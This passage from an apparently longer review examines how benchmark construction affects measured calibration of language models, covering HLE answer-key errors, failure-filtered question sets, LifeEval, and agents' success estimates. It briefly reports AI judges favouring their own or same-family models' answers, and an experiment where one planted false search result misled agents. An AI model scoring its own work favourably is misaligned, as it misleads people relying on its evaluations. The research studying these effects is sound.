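The problem therefore grows as the filtering models improve. It can also affect a pool that most experts would consider clean. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts for HLE had contained wrong answer keys that no model matched, those 2,100 questions would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers.

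Wrong answer keys distort calibration more than many other results. When the key is wrong, a model that knows the answer and gives it with 98% confidence is scored as having made a confident mistake. If 15% of the keys were wrong, a model that knew everything and was certain of every answer would appear overconfident by 15 percentage points. Measured discrimination would also suffer, because some of a model's best-founded answers would count as errors.

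Careful review can remove questions with wrong reference answers, but it can also leave far fewer questions. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions left after checking that people could solve them. A further audit removed 115 of these groups, nearly half, because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

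HLE's questions are much harder to check. Its organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. They later ran a public search for errors and examined samples of the questions more closely. From a final audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. The figure was about 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2025 announcement by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

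Physicists found a similar problem while preparing *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models check each other's reasoning. Of the 99 HLE physics questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The 99 were short-answer questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may not hold for the whole exam.

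### What corrected keys did to measured calibration

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted the question up to eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. The models' results give a rough estimate of how many questions had a revised wording or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on those questions and by 10 points on the whole text-only set. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 26% of the set. Results for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

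The table gives accuracy and calibration error before and after the corrections.

| Model | Accuracy, all text questions | Calibration error, all text questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
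| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

On the revised questions, much of the apparent overconfidence came from faults in the benchmark. Over the whole set, however, the corrections reduced calibration error on HLE by only 7 to 10 points, which is between an eighth and a fifth of its original size.

The true effect could be larger, because the 689 uncertain questions may contain more wrong keys. It could also be smaller, because models suggested some of the repairs and helped to check them, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but Alibaba also makes two of the eight models in the comparison. A review by people who had not seen any model's answer would settle this better.

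Models' confidence was also slightly lower when a question was badly worded. After Zhai and colleagues repaired such questions, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. They suggest using low confidence to find flawed questions. This can work for ambiguous wording, but not for a clear question with a wrong answer key, because nothing in the question reveals the error.

### Whether a filter is unfair to the model behind it

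A model used to filter benchmark questions may look worse than its rivals only because the filter kept the questions that model got wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on 18 pre-chatbot language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples, removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

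Phang and colleagues applied each model's filter to four existing tests and scored all 18 models on the remaining questions. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. On one test, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%.

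Filtering usually lowered the filtering model's rank the most. Models dropped several places on tests filtered with them, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to another. Some of this instability is expected, because a few answers can change a model's rank when all scores are close to chance.

They found signs of the same effect in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such test, which targeted a model called RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as guessing would, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below that. This evidence is more limited because only two of the 18 models had been targets in such tests.

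Stronger filters also left more examples whose correct label human annotators disagreed on. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. We would expect this pattern if stronger filters left a larger share of examples with wrong answer keys.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, and the models were much weaker than current ones. The 2025 results for HLE allow a limited comparison of newer models. The four models used to filter its questions averaged 5% accuracy and 86 points of calibration error, compared with 8% and 81 points for the other four. The other four did better, as expected, but they included newer reasoning models that would probably have done better anyway. Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, did about as badly as GPT-4o, which was. On HLE, models left out of the filter had little advantage, perhaps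 because the questions were far too hard for all eight models or because the models made the same mistakes.

Using several models spreads the disadvantage, but only among the models in the panel. A developer whose model was left out may still gain an advantage, and comparing that model's calibration with the others' would be unfair even if every answer key were correct.

### Questions written by language models

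Hiring experts to write thousands of questions is slow and expensive, so benchmark makers increasingly have models write them. AA-Omniscience uses an AI agent that turns facts from published documents into questions, then revises or removes the poor ones. For example, the agent changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, so that only one answer would fit. It removed a question about the last-modified date of a page of Python documentation, because that tests knowledge of the source rather than the subject.

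The answer key comes from the document, and people review the results. This protects against answers that a model made up, but not against errors in the source or facts taken out of context. The method also limits questions to those with a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, whereas a lawyer or doctor may want advice that no single document states.

When a model writes questions without such documents, the results may favour that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for one another to translate, mostly in languages with little written material online, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model ranked itself first overall when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations into English.

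The study compared the rank that a model gave itself, from first to third, with the rank it received from the other two models' tests. When the model both wrote the texts and graded the translations, it gave itself an average advantage of between 0.26 and 0.55 of a rank. When it only wrote the texts and an independent program graded the translations, the advantage was between 0.09 and 0.24. Writing the questions can therefore bias a comparison, but grading added substantially to the bias.

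This is partly because the models wrote a narrow range of texts. Their instructions were to vary the topic, length and style, yet all three used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same short phrases many times, and Gemini translated such texts better than the other models did. When the models had to supply a reference translation along with each text, they also wrote texts that were easier for them to translate.

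The bias may be weaker in languages such as English, where Xu and colleagues report that models write more varied texts with few features peculiar to one model. But they also found that models favoured themselves when they wrote and graded open-ended chat questions. *Silencer* (2025) likewise found that models tend to favour themselves when they write benchmarks, and traced this to several causes. Some of the models it tested did worse than expected on machine-written benchmarks.

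*Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much AI models acting as judges favour their own answers and those of models in the same family, after allowing for answer quality. GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers. Two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

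Such favouritism has less scope when the correct answer is a short fact. Humanity's First Exam uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its grader, and Gemini also generated most of its images, yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on questions with images. When Kelly and colleagues had an Anthropic model check the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly acceptable.

Self-written questions and filtering on failure can bias measures of overconfidence in opposite directions. If a model writes its own test questions and avoids subjects it handles badly, it will get more questions right and look less overconfident than it would on a fair sample. If the test's maker then discards the questions the model gets right, the model will look more overconfident. AA-Omniscience used an agent to write its questions and models from many laboratories to check their difficulty, so the two effects could partly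 cancel or one could dominate, and readers cannot tell which happened from the scores alone.

### What hard question sets are good for

Hard sets make it easier to distinguish strong models. Suppose one model is right on 99% of everyday questions and another on 99.5%. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, they would make about 10 and 5 mistakes, and luck could easily produce that difference. On a set where they fail hundreds of times, a real difference is much easier to detect. The ranking may not carry over to everyday questions, though, especially if the questions were chosen because one of the models got them wrong.

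They also uncover confident mistakes that a random sample would rarely contain. A developer needs many examples of these mistakes to work out why a model is sometimes 99% sure of a wrong answer.

Phan and colleagues also argue that models with such low accuracy on HLE should recognise their uncertainty instead of giving confident wrong answers. This argument has some force because HLE questions can be visibly very hard. A question about tendons attached to a particular bone in hummingbirds does not look like an ordinary request, whereas a misleading question about two cities does. High confidence on visibly specialised questions is therefore better evidence of a real fault than overconfidence on questions that look routine.

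But even a model that recognised the difficulty could not have worked out its accuracy from the questions alone. Contributors had thrown out the specialised questions that models could answer, and those looked much like the ones they kept.

Fixed hard sets can also show change over time, as long as the questions and answer keys stay the same and new models have not seen the answers in training. They are least suited to estimating how overconfident a model is on average in use, because none of the benchmarks described here is a random sample from a defined population of users' questions. Jackson and colleagues, who classify models as more or less reliable on their AA-Omniscience test, similarly warn against assuming that the classification would hold on questions of a different difficulty.

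## Experiments on the confidence of language models

The students in Konstanz could judge random pairs of German cities well because they had been hearing about those cities for years. A language model's confidence must also come from experience. One source is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Another is later training, in which developers turn it into an assistant by rewarding good answers. Neither gives the model a random sample of the questions users ask, so it could be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly on another.

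### Where a model could learn its confidence

Pretraining favours accurate probabilities. If a certain kind of sentence continues with "Paris" 80% of the time, a model makes the smallest average error by giving that token a probability of 80%. Its token probabilities should therefore be calibrated on text like its training text.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. When the answer options were labelled with letters, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including one designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, calibration error showed no noticeable relationship with accuracy, so hard questions do not make every measure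 of confidence too high. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. After training on trivia questions, the largest models' predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly too low on other tasks. Adding arithmetic, programming and text completion to the training improved calibration. But the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence on school mathematics problems, which neither round of training included. As with the students who judged only the largest American cities, confidence learned on one class of questions did not suit another.

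Later training can worsen the calibration that pretraining produces. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Flattening the models' probabilities by the same amount on three different tests largely fixed the problem. The training had made the probabilities too extreme, but they still contained much of the information about which answers were likely to be right.

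*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined how much a model's answers agree in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. By this measure, nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Training to follow instructions or reasoning step by step could disrupt this calibration. Pretrained models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions became underconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found that rewording a question changed the chat version's answers more than the pretrained version's.

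Developers can also train models directly for calibration. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and for giving more consistent answers when it is right than when it is wrong. Such training needs questions with known answers, so it fits the model's confidence to the questions the developer chooses. If those are unusually hard, the model may become too cautious on ordinary ones.

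Most of these results concern token probabilities or repeated answers, and may not hold for stated confidence.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, five of them reasoning models. They report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The table shows their results on each question set, averaged over the 11 models.

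| Question set | Questions | Mean stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ, school science | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval, age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| BoolQ, yes/no facts | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval, checking a given answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |

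The overall average depends on how much each set counts. If every question in the table counts equally, confidence is 81% and accuracy is 72%, the same 9-point gap as in the reported averages. If every set counts equally, the gap is 7 points. If only the reading and science questions counted, the models would be underconfident. There is no single correct weighting, because the six sets are not samples from a common population.

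Low accuracy does not explain all the differences. The models got 82% of the BoolQ questions right and were still overconfident by 10 points, whereas people tend to be underconfident on sets that easy. BoolQ consists of questions that people typed into Google. Eight of the 11 models scored between 83% and 86% on it, although their scores on other sets varied widely. Some of BoolQ's listed answers may therefore be wrong or out of date, which would make all the models look more overconfident.

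The logic puzzles show that a set of questions can be hard for one model and easy for another. Four models solved at least 95% of them, and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3 had a stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%, for a score of −15. GPT-4o had a stated confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%, for a score of +50. One generation of models can therefore be overconfident on a benchmark and the next underconfident on the same questions.

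HaluEval measures models' confidence in answers supplied to them. Michael and colleagues told models that each answer was their own and asked how likely it was to be correct. The test's makers had fixed the "accuracy" at 52% by making about half of the answers false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, compared with 54% for o3. Claude Sonnet 4 would have looked well calibrated if nearly all the answers had been true.

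The researchers also kept only the questions that all 11 models had answered in a usable form. This reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86, and those left may not be typical. They dropped 54 responses in which models replied "maybe" or said they were unsure, but these were too few to affect the averages much.

Results for newer models also vary with the type of question. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 handwritten multiple-choice questions of four types: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of a particular word from a book, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. It got 76% right, with an expected calibration error of 7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model had a calibration error of 32 points, even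 after Zhai and colleagues had corrected the questions.

On questions about unknowable facts, strong models usually stated 25% confidence, which is appropriate for a blind guess among four options, but they answered correctly more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were less plausible than intended. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but it was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and words from books.

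### Setting the difficulty with life tables

When a model's confidence differs between tests, the cause may be their difficulty or something else about them. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age and the permitted error (the "radius"), which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

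The researchers did not check each guess against one person's death. They calculated its chance of being right from US government life tables. For a guess ŷ, a radius r, a minimum age a and a sex s, this is

$$p(\hat y,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),$$

where Sᵢ is the probability that someone who has reached age a will live to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that a person of age i dies before the next birthday. The sum is the share of such people who die within r years of the guessed age.

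The tables also give the best possible guess for each question, which has an average chance of 57% of being right across the set. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were nearly as good as possible, and any large mismatch comes from their confidence.

This design removes one statistical cause of the hard-easy effect, because luck cannot raise or lower the measured accuracy, but the effect still appeared.

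| Radius | Mean stated confidence | Chance of being right | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The lower limit of the confidence scale is unlikely to explain the 1-year result. If models' reported confidence were 9.6% plus random error, with negative values reported as zero, the error would need a standard deviation of more than 70 percentage points to raise the average to 34.2%.

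A test builder could get almost any verdict by mixing these two kinds of question. If a share e of the questions has the 20-year radius, the overconfidence score is

$$24.6(1-e)-11.5e.$$

An even mix of easy and hard questions gives a score of +6.6 points, and a test with 90% easy questions gives −7.9. At about 68% easy questions the score is zero, so the models would look well calibrated on average.

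But the selection of questions explains only part of the models' miscalibration. The quiz about German cities misled people because the exceptional pairs looked like ordinary ones. In LifeEval, by contrast, each question includes the radius, and guessing an age at death to within a year is obviously harder than to within 20. A calibrated model would state about 10% confidence on the hard questions and 92% on the easy ones, and would score zero with any mix. The mix affects the models' scores only because they adjust their confidence too little. From the smaller radius to the larger, their chance of being right rises by 82 percentage points, but their confidence rises by only 46. Even in the mix where they score zero, their confidence is wrong by about 16 points on average.

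The models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues defined difficulty as one minus the chance that the best guess is right, and calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with it. A slope of 0 means that the model adjusts fully, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly adjusts.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Chance of being right | Slope |
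|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 54% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 48% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

The slope measures how much a model's result depends on the choice of questions. If LifeEval were 30 points harder on average, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence score would rise by about 30 points and DeepSeek-R1's by less than 2. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others.

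Some of the good results may come from memory, since the life tables are public. A judge model found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from the tables in about 71% of their answers. It found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, so a model can adjust well without recalling the tables. Doing well on LifeEval did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence and got 42% right.

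Michael and colleagues conclude that hard questions explain only part of the models' overconfidence. They suggest that models may also lack relevant knowledge without detecting that it is missing.

### People and models on the same questions

Giving people the same questions is another way to check whether the questions cause the measured overconfidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used a program to generate yes/no reasoning problems with known answers that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The five models tested overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). People who answered questions from a subset of these problems stated 70% confidence and got 66% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people but far more overconfident.

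The problems therefore did not make everybody overconfident. People chose 50% for about a third of their answers, while all five models had similarly high confidence despite large differences in accuracy. The program may still have happened to produce questions that mislead models but not people. People and models were unsure about different questions, and the correlation between their average confidence on each question was only 0.08.

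Sun and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o's or o1's confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 25 points. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least overrate themselves most. But filtering on failure can produce nearly as steep a fall in a system that was calibrated before the filtering. With the filter described earlier, which keeps every failure and a quarter of the successes, such a system's accuracy drops by 19 points as its confidence falls from 90% to 80%.

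Filtering the questions cannot explain mistakes made at full confidence, since a calibrated system makes no mistakes when it is certain. The three most accurate models were wrong 14% to 20% of the time when they were certain. People were wrong 19% of the time when they were certain, so this problem is not unique to models.

A trivia contest gave a similar result, but with questions chosen to make a model answer wrongly. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) had expert writers produce 243 questions, each with at least five sentences of clues that become steadily easier. In live matches, 17 teams of people and three models competed to interrupt with the right answer. For most of each question, the top models were more accurate than all but the best quarter of the people. Yet people were usually better at judging when to answer. When they knew the answer, people interrupted more than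 half the time, and the models less than 45% of the time. The models were also typically more likely to interrupt with a wrong answer.

The writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked. They were told to keep it from answering correctly until near the end, and to keep its confidence low if it answered correctly early. Sung and colleagues also encouraged clues that led it to a confident wrong answer. In the contest, later models showed the same two faults, and two of those models came from the same company as GPT-3.5. Nobody had selected clues because they misled people in this way.

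The models' rule for interrupting added to the problem, because the researchers set each model's confidence threshold on ordinary trivia questions and then applied it to questions designed to make a model confidently wrong. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will be too low on these, just as 91% confidence in the soccer clue is too high on a quiz full of exceptions. In the contest, experienced players handled these questions better than the models did, but that result gives little idea of how the two would compare on ordinary trivia.

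### The same questions with misleading evidence

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of misleading clues. The researchers created four imaginary worlds with more than 15,000 articles about invented laws, companies and events. Models had to answer 587 questions by searching these articles. In the standard condition, the search engine ranked articles by relevance. In the misleading condition, the researchers placed one convincing false article at the top of the first search's results and left all the true articles available.

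| Model | Correct, standard search | Correct, misleading search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. In one case, GPT-4o had to find the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles correctly gave the fine as $2.5 million, while one false article gave it as $8.7 million. GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. GPT-5 sometimes read several of the true articles and still gave the false figure.

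Because the questions and models were the same in both conditions, neither the topic nor the models' background knowledge can explain the difference. This is direct evidence that misleading information can lower a model's accuracy without a matching fall in confidence. The effect on average accuracy depends on how often such cases occur. GPT-5's accuracy falls by 47 points on a test made up entirely of such searches, but its average accuracy would fall by only about half a point if one search in 100 had an article like this at the top.

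Unlike someone facing a misleading pair of cities, the models had access to the information needed to detect the error. Shah and Ozgur instructed them to be sceptical and compare sources, and set no limit on searches. Yet GPT-5 searched and read hardly more when the evidence conflicted, making 6.6 searches and readings per question in the misleading condition and 6.5 in the standard one. People got 98% right with standard search and 93% with misleading search, although Shah and Ozgur tested them on only 50 questions from one world.

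Even the standard condition's accuracy figures are weak evidence about searches on the real web. The researchers had removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching and had made 43% of the websites unreliable.

### How the question set affects discrimination

A model's discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also depends on how many very easy and very hard questions a test contains.

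Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then had them try. For each question, they scored the models' shared confidence and shared performance, and compared the two. They then repeated the comparison on only the "contentious" questions, excluding any that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models were confident about, or answered correctly.

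| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, general knowledge | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH, competition mathematics | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH, mathematics | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench, legal reasoning | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On SQuAD, confidence mostly separated questions that nearly every model could answer from questions that almost none could. It was much less informative about the questions in between.

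Part of this drop occurs because correlations usually shrink when the cases become more alike, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. In a simple linear model, this effect alone would produce the fall from 0.59 to 0.23 if the contentious questions varied about a third as much in difficulty as the full set. So the lower figure does not prove that the models' confidence is worse on contentious questions, though it does describe how useful their confidence would be to someone who needs help only with such questions.

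Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities, beyond what is hard for language models in general. They checked whether the more confident model did better when one model predicted it could answer a question and another predicted it could not. On SQuAD, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.04, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models often solved the problem before stating whether they could.

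For nearly every model examined more closely, the average confidence of all 20 models predicted its success at least as well as its own repeated judgements did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 with the group's average confidence and 0.62 with its own.

Earlier work had found slightly more self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability on different data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Their experiment involved special training, whereas Moran and Whiting asked ordinary models for a single yes or no, a format that may hide small differences in confidence.

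If questions that look easy to one model mostly look easy to others too, filtering questions by one model's failures is more likely to distort another model's result.

### Forecasts of a total score

In the Konstanz experiments, people who took a tricky quiz were overconfident about single answers but predicted their total scores fairly accurately. Language models are trained on text about many quizzes and exams, so their predictions might also be more accurate for a whole set of questions than for single answers.

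*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on groups of ten science questions at high school, college and expert level. In one version, a model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it made the estimate without answering, and the researchers measured its accuracy separately.

When the models were asked for their confidence in the usual ways, it changed less with difficulty than people's confidence did in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions. Having the models forecast a total after answering did not solve the problem. On expert physics questions, Claude 3 Sonnet got 24% right and had a calibration error of 65 points. When it forecast without answering, its accuracy was 27% and the error fell to 17 points.

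On college biology, where Claude 3 Sonnet got about 90% right, the answer-free forecasts raised its calibration error from 8 points to 17. Xu and colleagues note that the method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. A researcher who tested the method mainly on expert questions would therefore see a large improvement, while one who tested it on easy questions could conclude that it makes calibration worse.

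They also tried the prompts on GPT-4o with 100 questions each from Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google, and the version they used keeps only those with short answers in Wikipedia. OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions to be hard for the earlier GPT-4.

| What GPT-4o had to estimate | Natural Questions: confidence / correct | SimpleQA: confidence / correct |
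|---|---|---|
| Chance that each answer is right | 77% / 74% | 87% / 31% |
| Total score, after answering | 78% / 74% | 78% / 36% |
| Total score, without answering | 75% / 74% | 25% / 36% |

GPT-4o was close to calibrated on the search questions with every prompt. On SimpleQA, it was overconfident by 56 points about single answers. Its forecast after answering was 78% on both sets, so it did not seem to adjust for a harder or trickier test. This differs from the pattern in Konstanz.

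When GPT-4o forecast its accuracy without answering the questions, its estimate for SimpleQA fell to 25%, 11 points too low. It could evidently detect that these questions were harder, but it did not use that information when it also had to answer them. With only 100 questions per set, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, far too small to explain the contrast between the sets.

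Models also predict only roughly how they or other systems will score. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) had language models predict an AI system's accuracy on a benchmark before anyone had graded its answers. The predictions were about as accurate as an estimate based on grading four to eight answers, which would typically miss by 15 to 25 points for a system that gets half the questions right. When Claude Opus 5.5 ranked pairs of systems, nearly all of its success came from being given their names. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave on sets of evaluation questions. Even when they were shown the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the results. When shown their own past results instead, they predicted their behaviour slightly less well than another model given the same record.

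### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on two question sets is the closest of these experiments to the Konstanz comparison of random and selected questions. But Natural Questions is not a random sample of everything people ask, and SimpleQA's questions cover more obscure facts than those in Natural Questions and were also chosen to make a model fail. None of these studies gave models both random and selected questions on the same subject, with the selection made before any model had answered.

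We therefore do not know how much of GPT-4o's 56 points came from OpenAI's search for failures, and how much would appear on any random sample of equally obscure facts. We also do not know whether models would score near zero for overconfidence on random questions from a familiar subject, as the Konstanz students did. A direct test would compare random and surprising questions from one list of facts. It would also include a random sample from a harder list, to show how much difficulty alone adds to the models' overconfidence.

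## Tests built from user conversations and real software work

A test built from real requests can still be unrepresentative, because its makers may rewrite the requests, drop those that are hard to mark, or keep only those that models fail, as many benchmark makers do. To judge whether overconfidence on such a test would also appear in everyday use, a reader has to check where the questions came from and how they were filtered or edited.

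### From developers' conversations to test questions

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Evaluation*, built a test called SimpleDevQA from WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They first studied a sample of these conversations to see what software developers ask for, and found that 39.6% of the tasks were questions about programming knowledge and 32.3% were requests to write code.

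The researchers then checked 1,000 of the knowledge conversations by hand. Only 17.1% contained a question with a single answer that was supported by evidence and would not change over time. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write new questions on the same topics as the real conversations, with the help of web pages.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Conversations that a classifier linked to software engineering | 376,888 |
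| Conversations left after a second model removed irrelevant ones | 103,112 |
| Random sample used as raw material | 3,000 |
| Questions GPT-4o wrote, three per conversation | 9,000 |
| Questions left after checks on clarity, complexity and answers | 6,020 |
| "Difficult" questions, which at least one of four strong models got wrong | 3,231 |
| "Easy" questions, which all four got right | 2,789 |
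| Final set after people checked the questions | 5,529 (2,740 difficult, 2,789 easy) |

The test takes its topics, but not its questions, from real use. For example, one user asked how to write code that follows the SOLID principles, a set of design rules. That question has many good answers, so the test instead contains short factual questions about such principles. The instructions to GPT-4o also ruled out questions that models could easily answer, so questions were being selected for difficulty before any model had failed one.

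Slightly more than half of the questions concern APIs and frameworks, which are ready-made code that programmers build on. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are realistic, because it reflects what developers want to know. The high share may also reflect which topics suit short factual questions.

The final human check removed 491 questions, all from the difficult group, or 15% of that group. One would expect more removals among questions that models "failed", but the checkers may also have looked less closely at the easy ones.

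In the calibration test, models stated their confidence after each answer. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, so users could find better answers by choosing the more confident ones. But all the models were overconfident, with accuracy well below their stated confidence.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the filter. The published accuracy figures cover only the difficult questions, and GPT-4o got 61.9% of those right. GPT-4o was one of the four filtering models, so it had answered all the easy questions correctly. If it did so again, its accuracy on the whole set would be about 81%. If the calibration test also left out the easy questions, and GPT-4o was about as confident on them as on the difficult ones, the omission alone would add 19 points to its overconfidence score.

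GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model that was not used in the filtering, got 67.7% of the difficult questions right, more than GPT-4o. The filtering probably adds less overconfidence to the results of models that were not used in it. SimpleDevQA therefore makes it likely that models are overconfident about the topics developers raise, but it cannot measure how overconfident they are on the questions developers actually type.

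### Coding agents that estimate their own success

Software tasks are easier to mark than conversations, because automatic tests can check whether a change to a program works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects. The average change covers 107 lines in about four files. Three models worked on the tasks as agents, meaning they could read and edit files and run commands by themselves.

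Other agents, running on the same model, then estimated the probability of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code. Others followed the work and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. A third group reviewed the finished change but could not run the tests. In another version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
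|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

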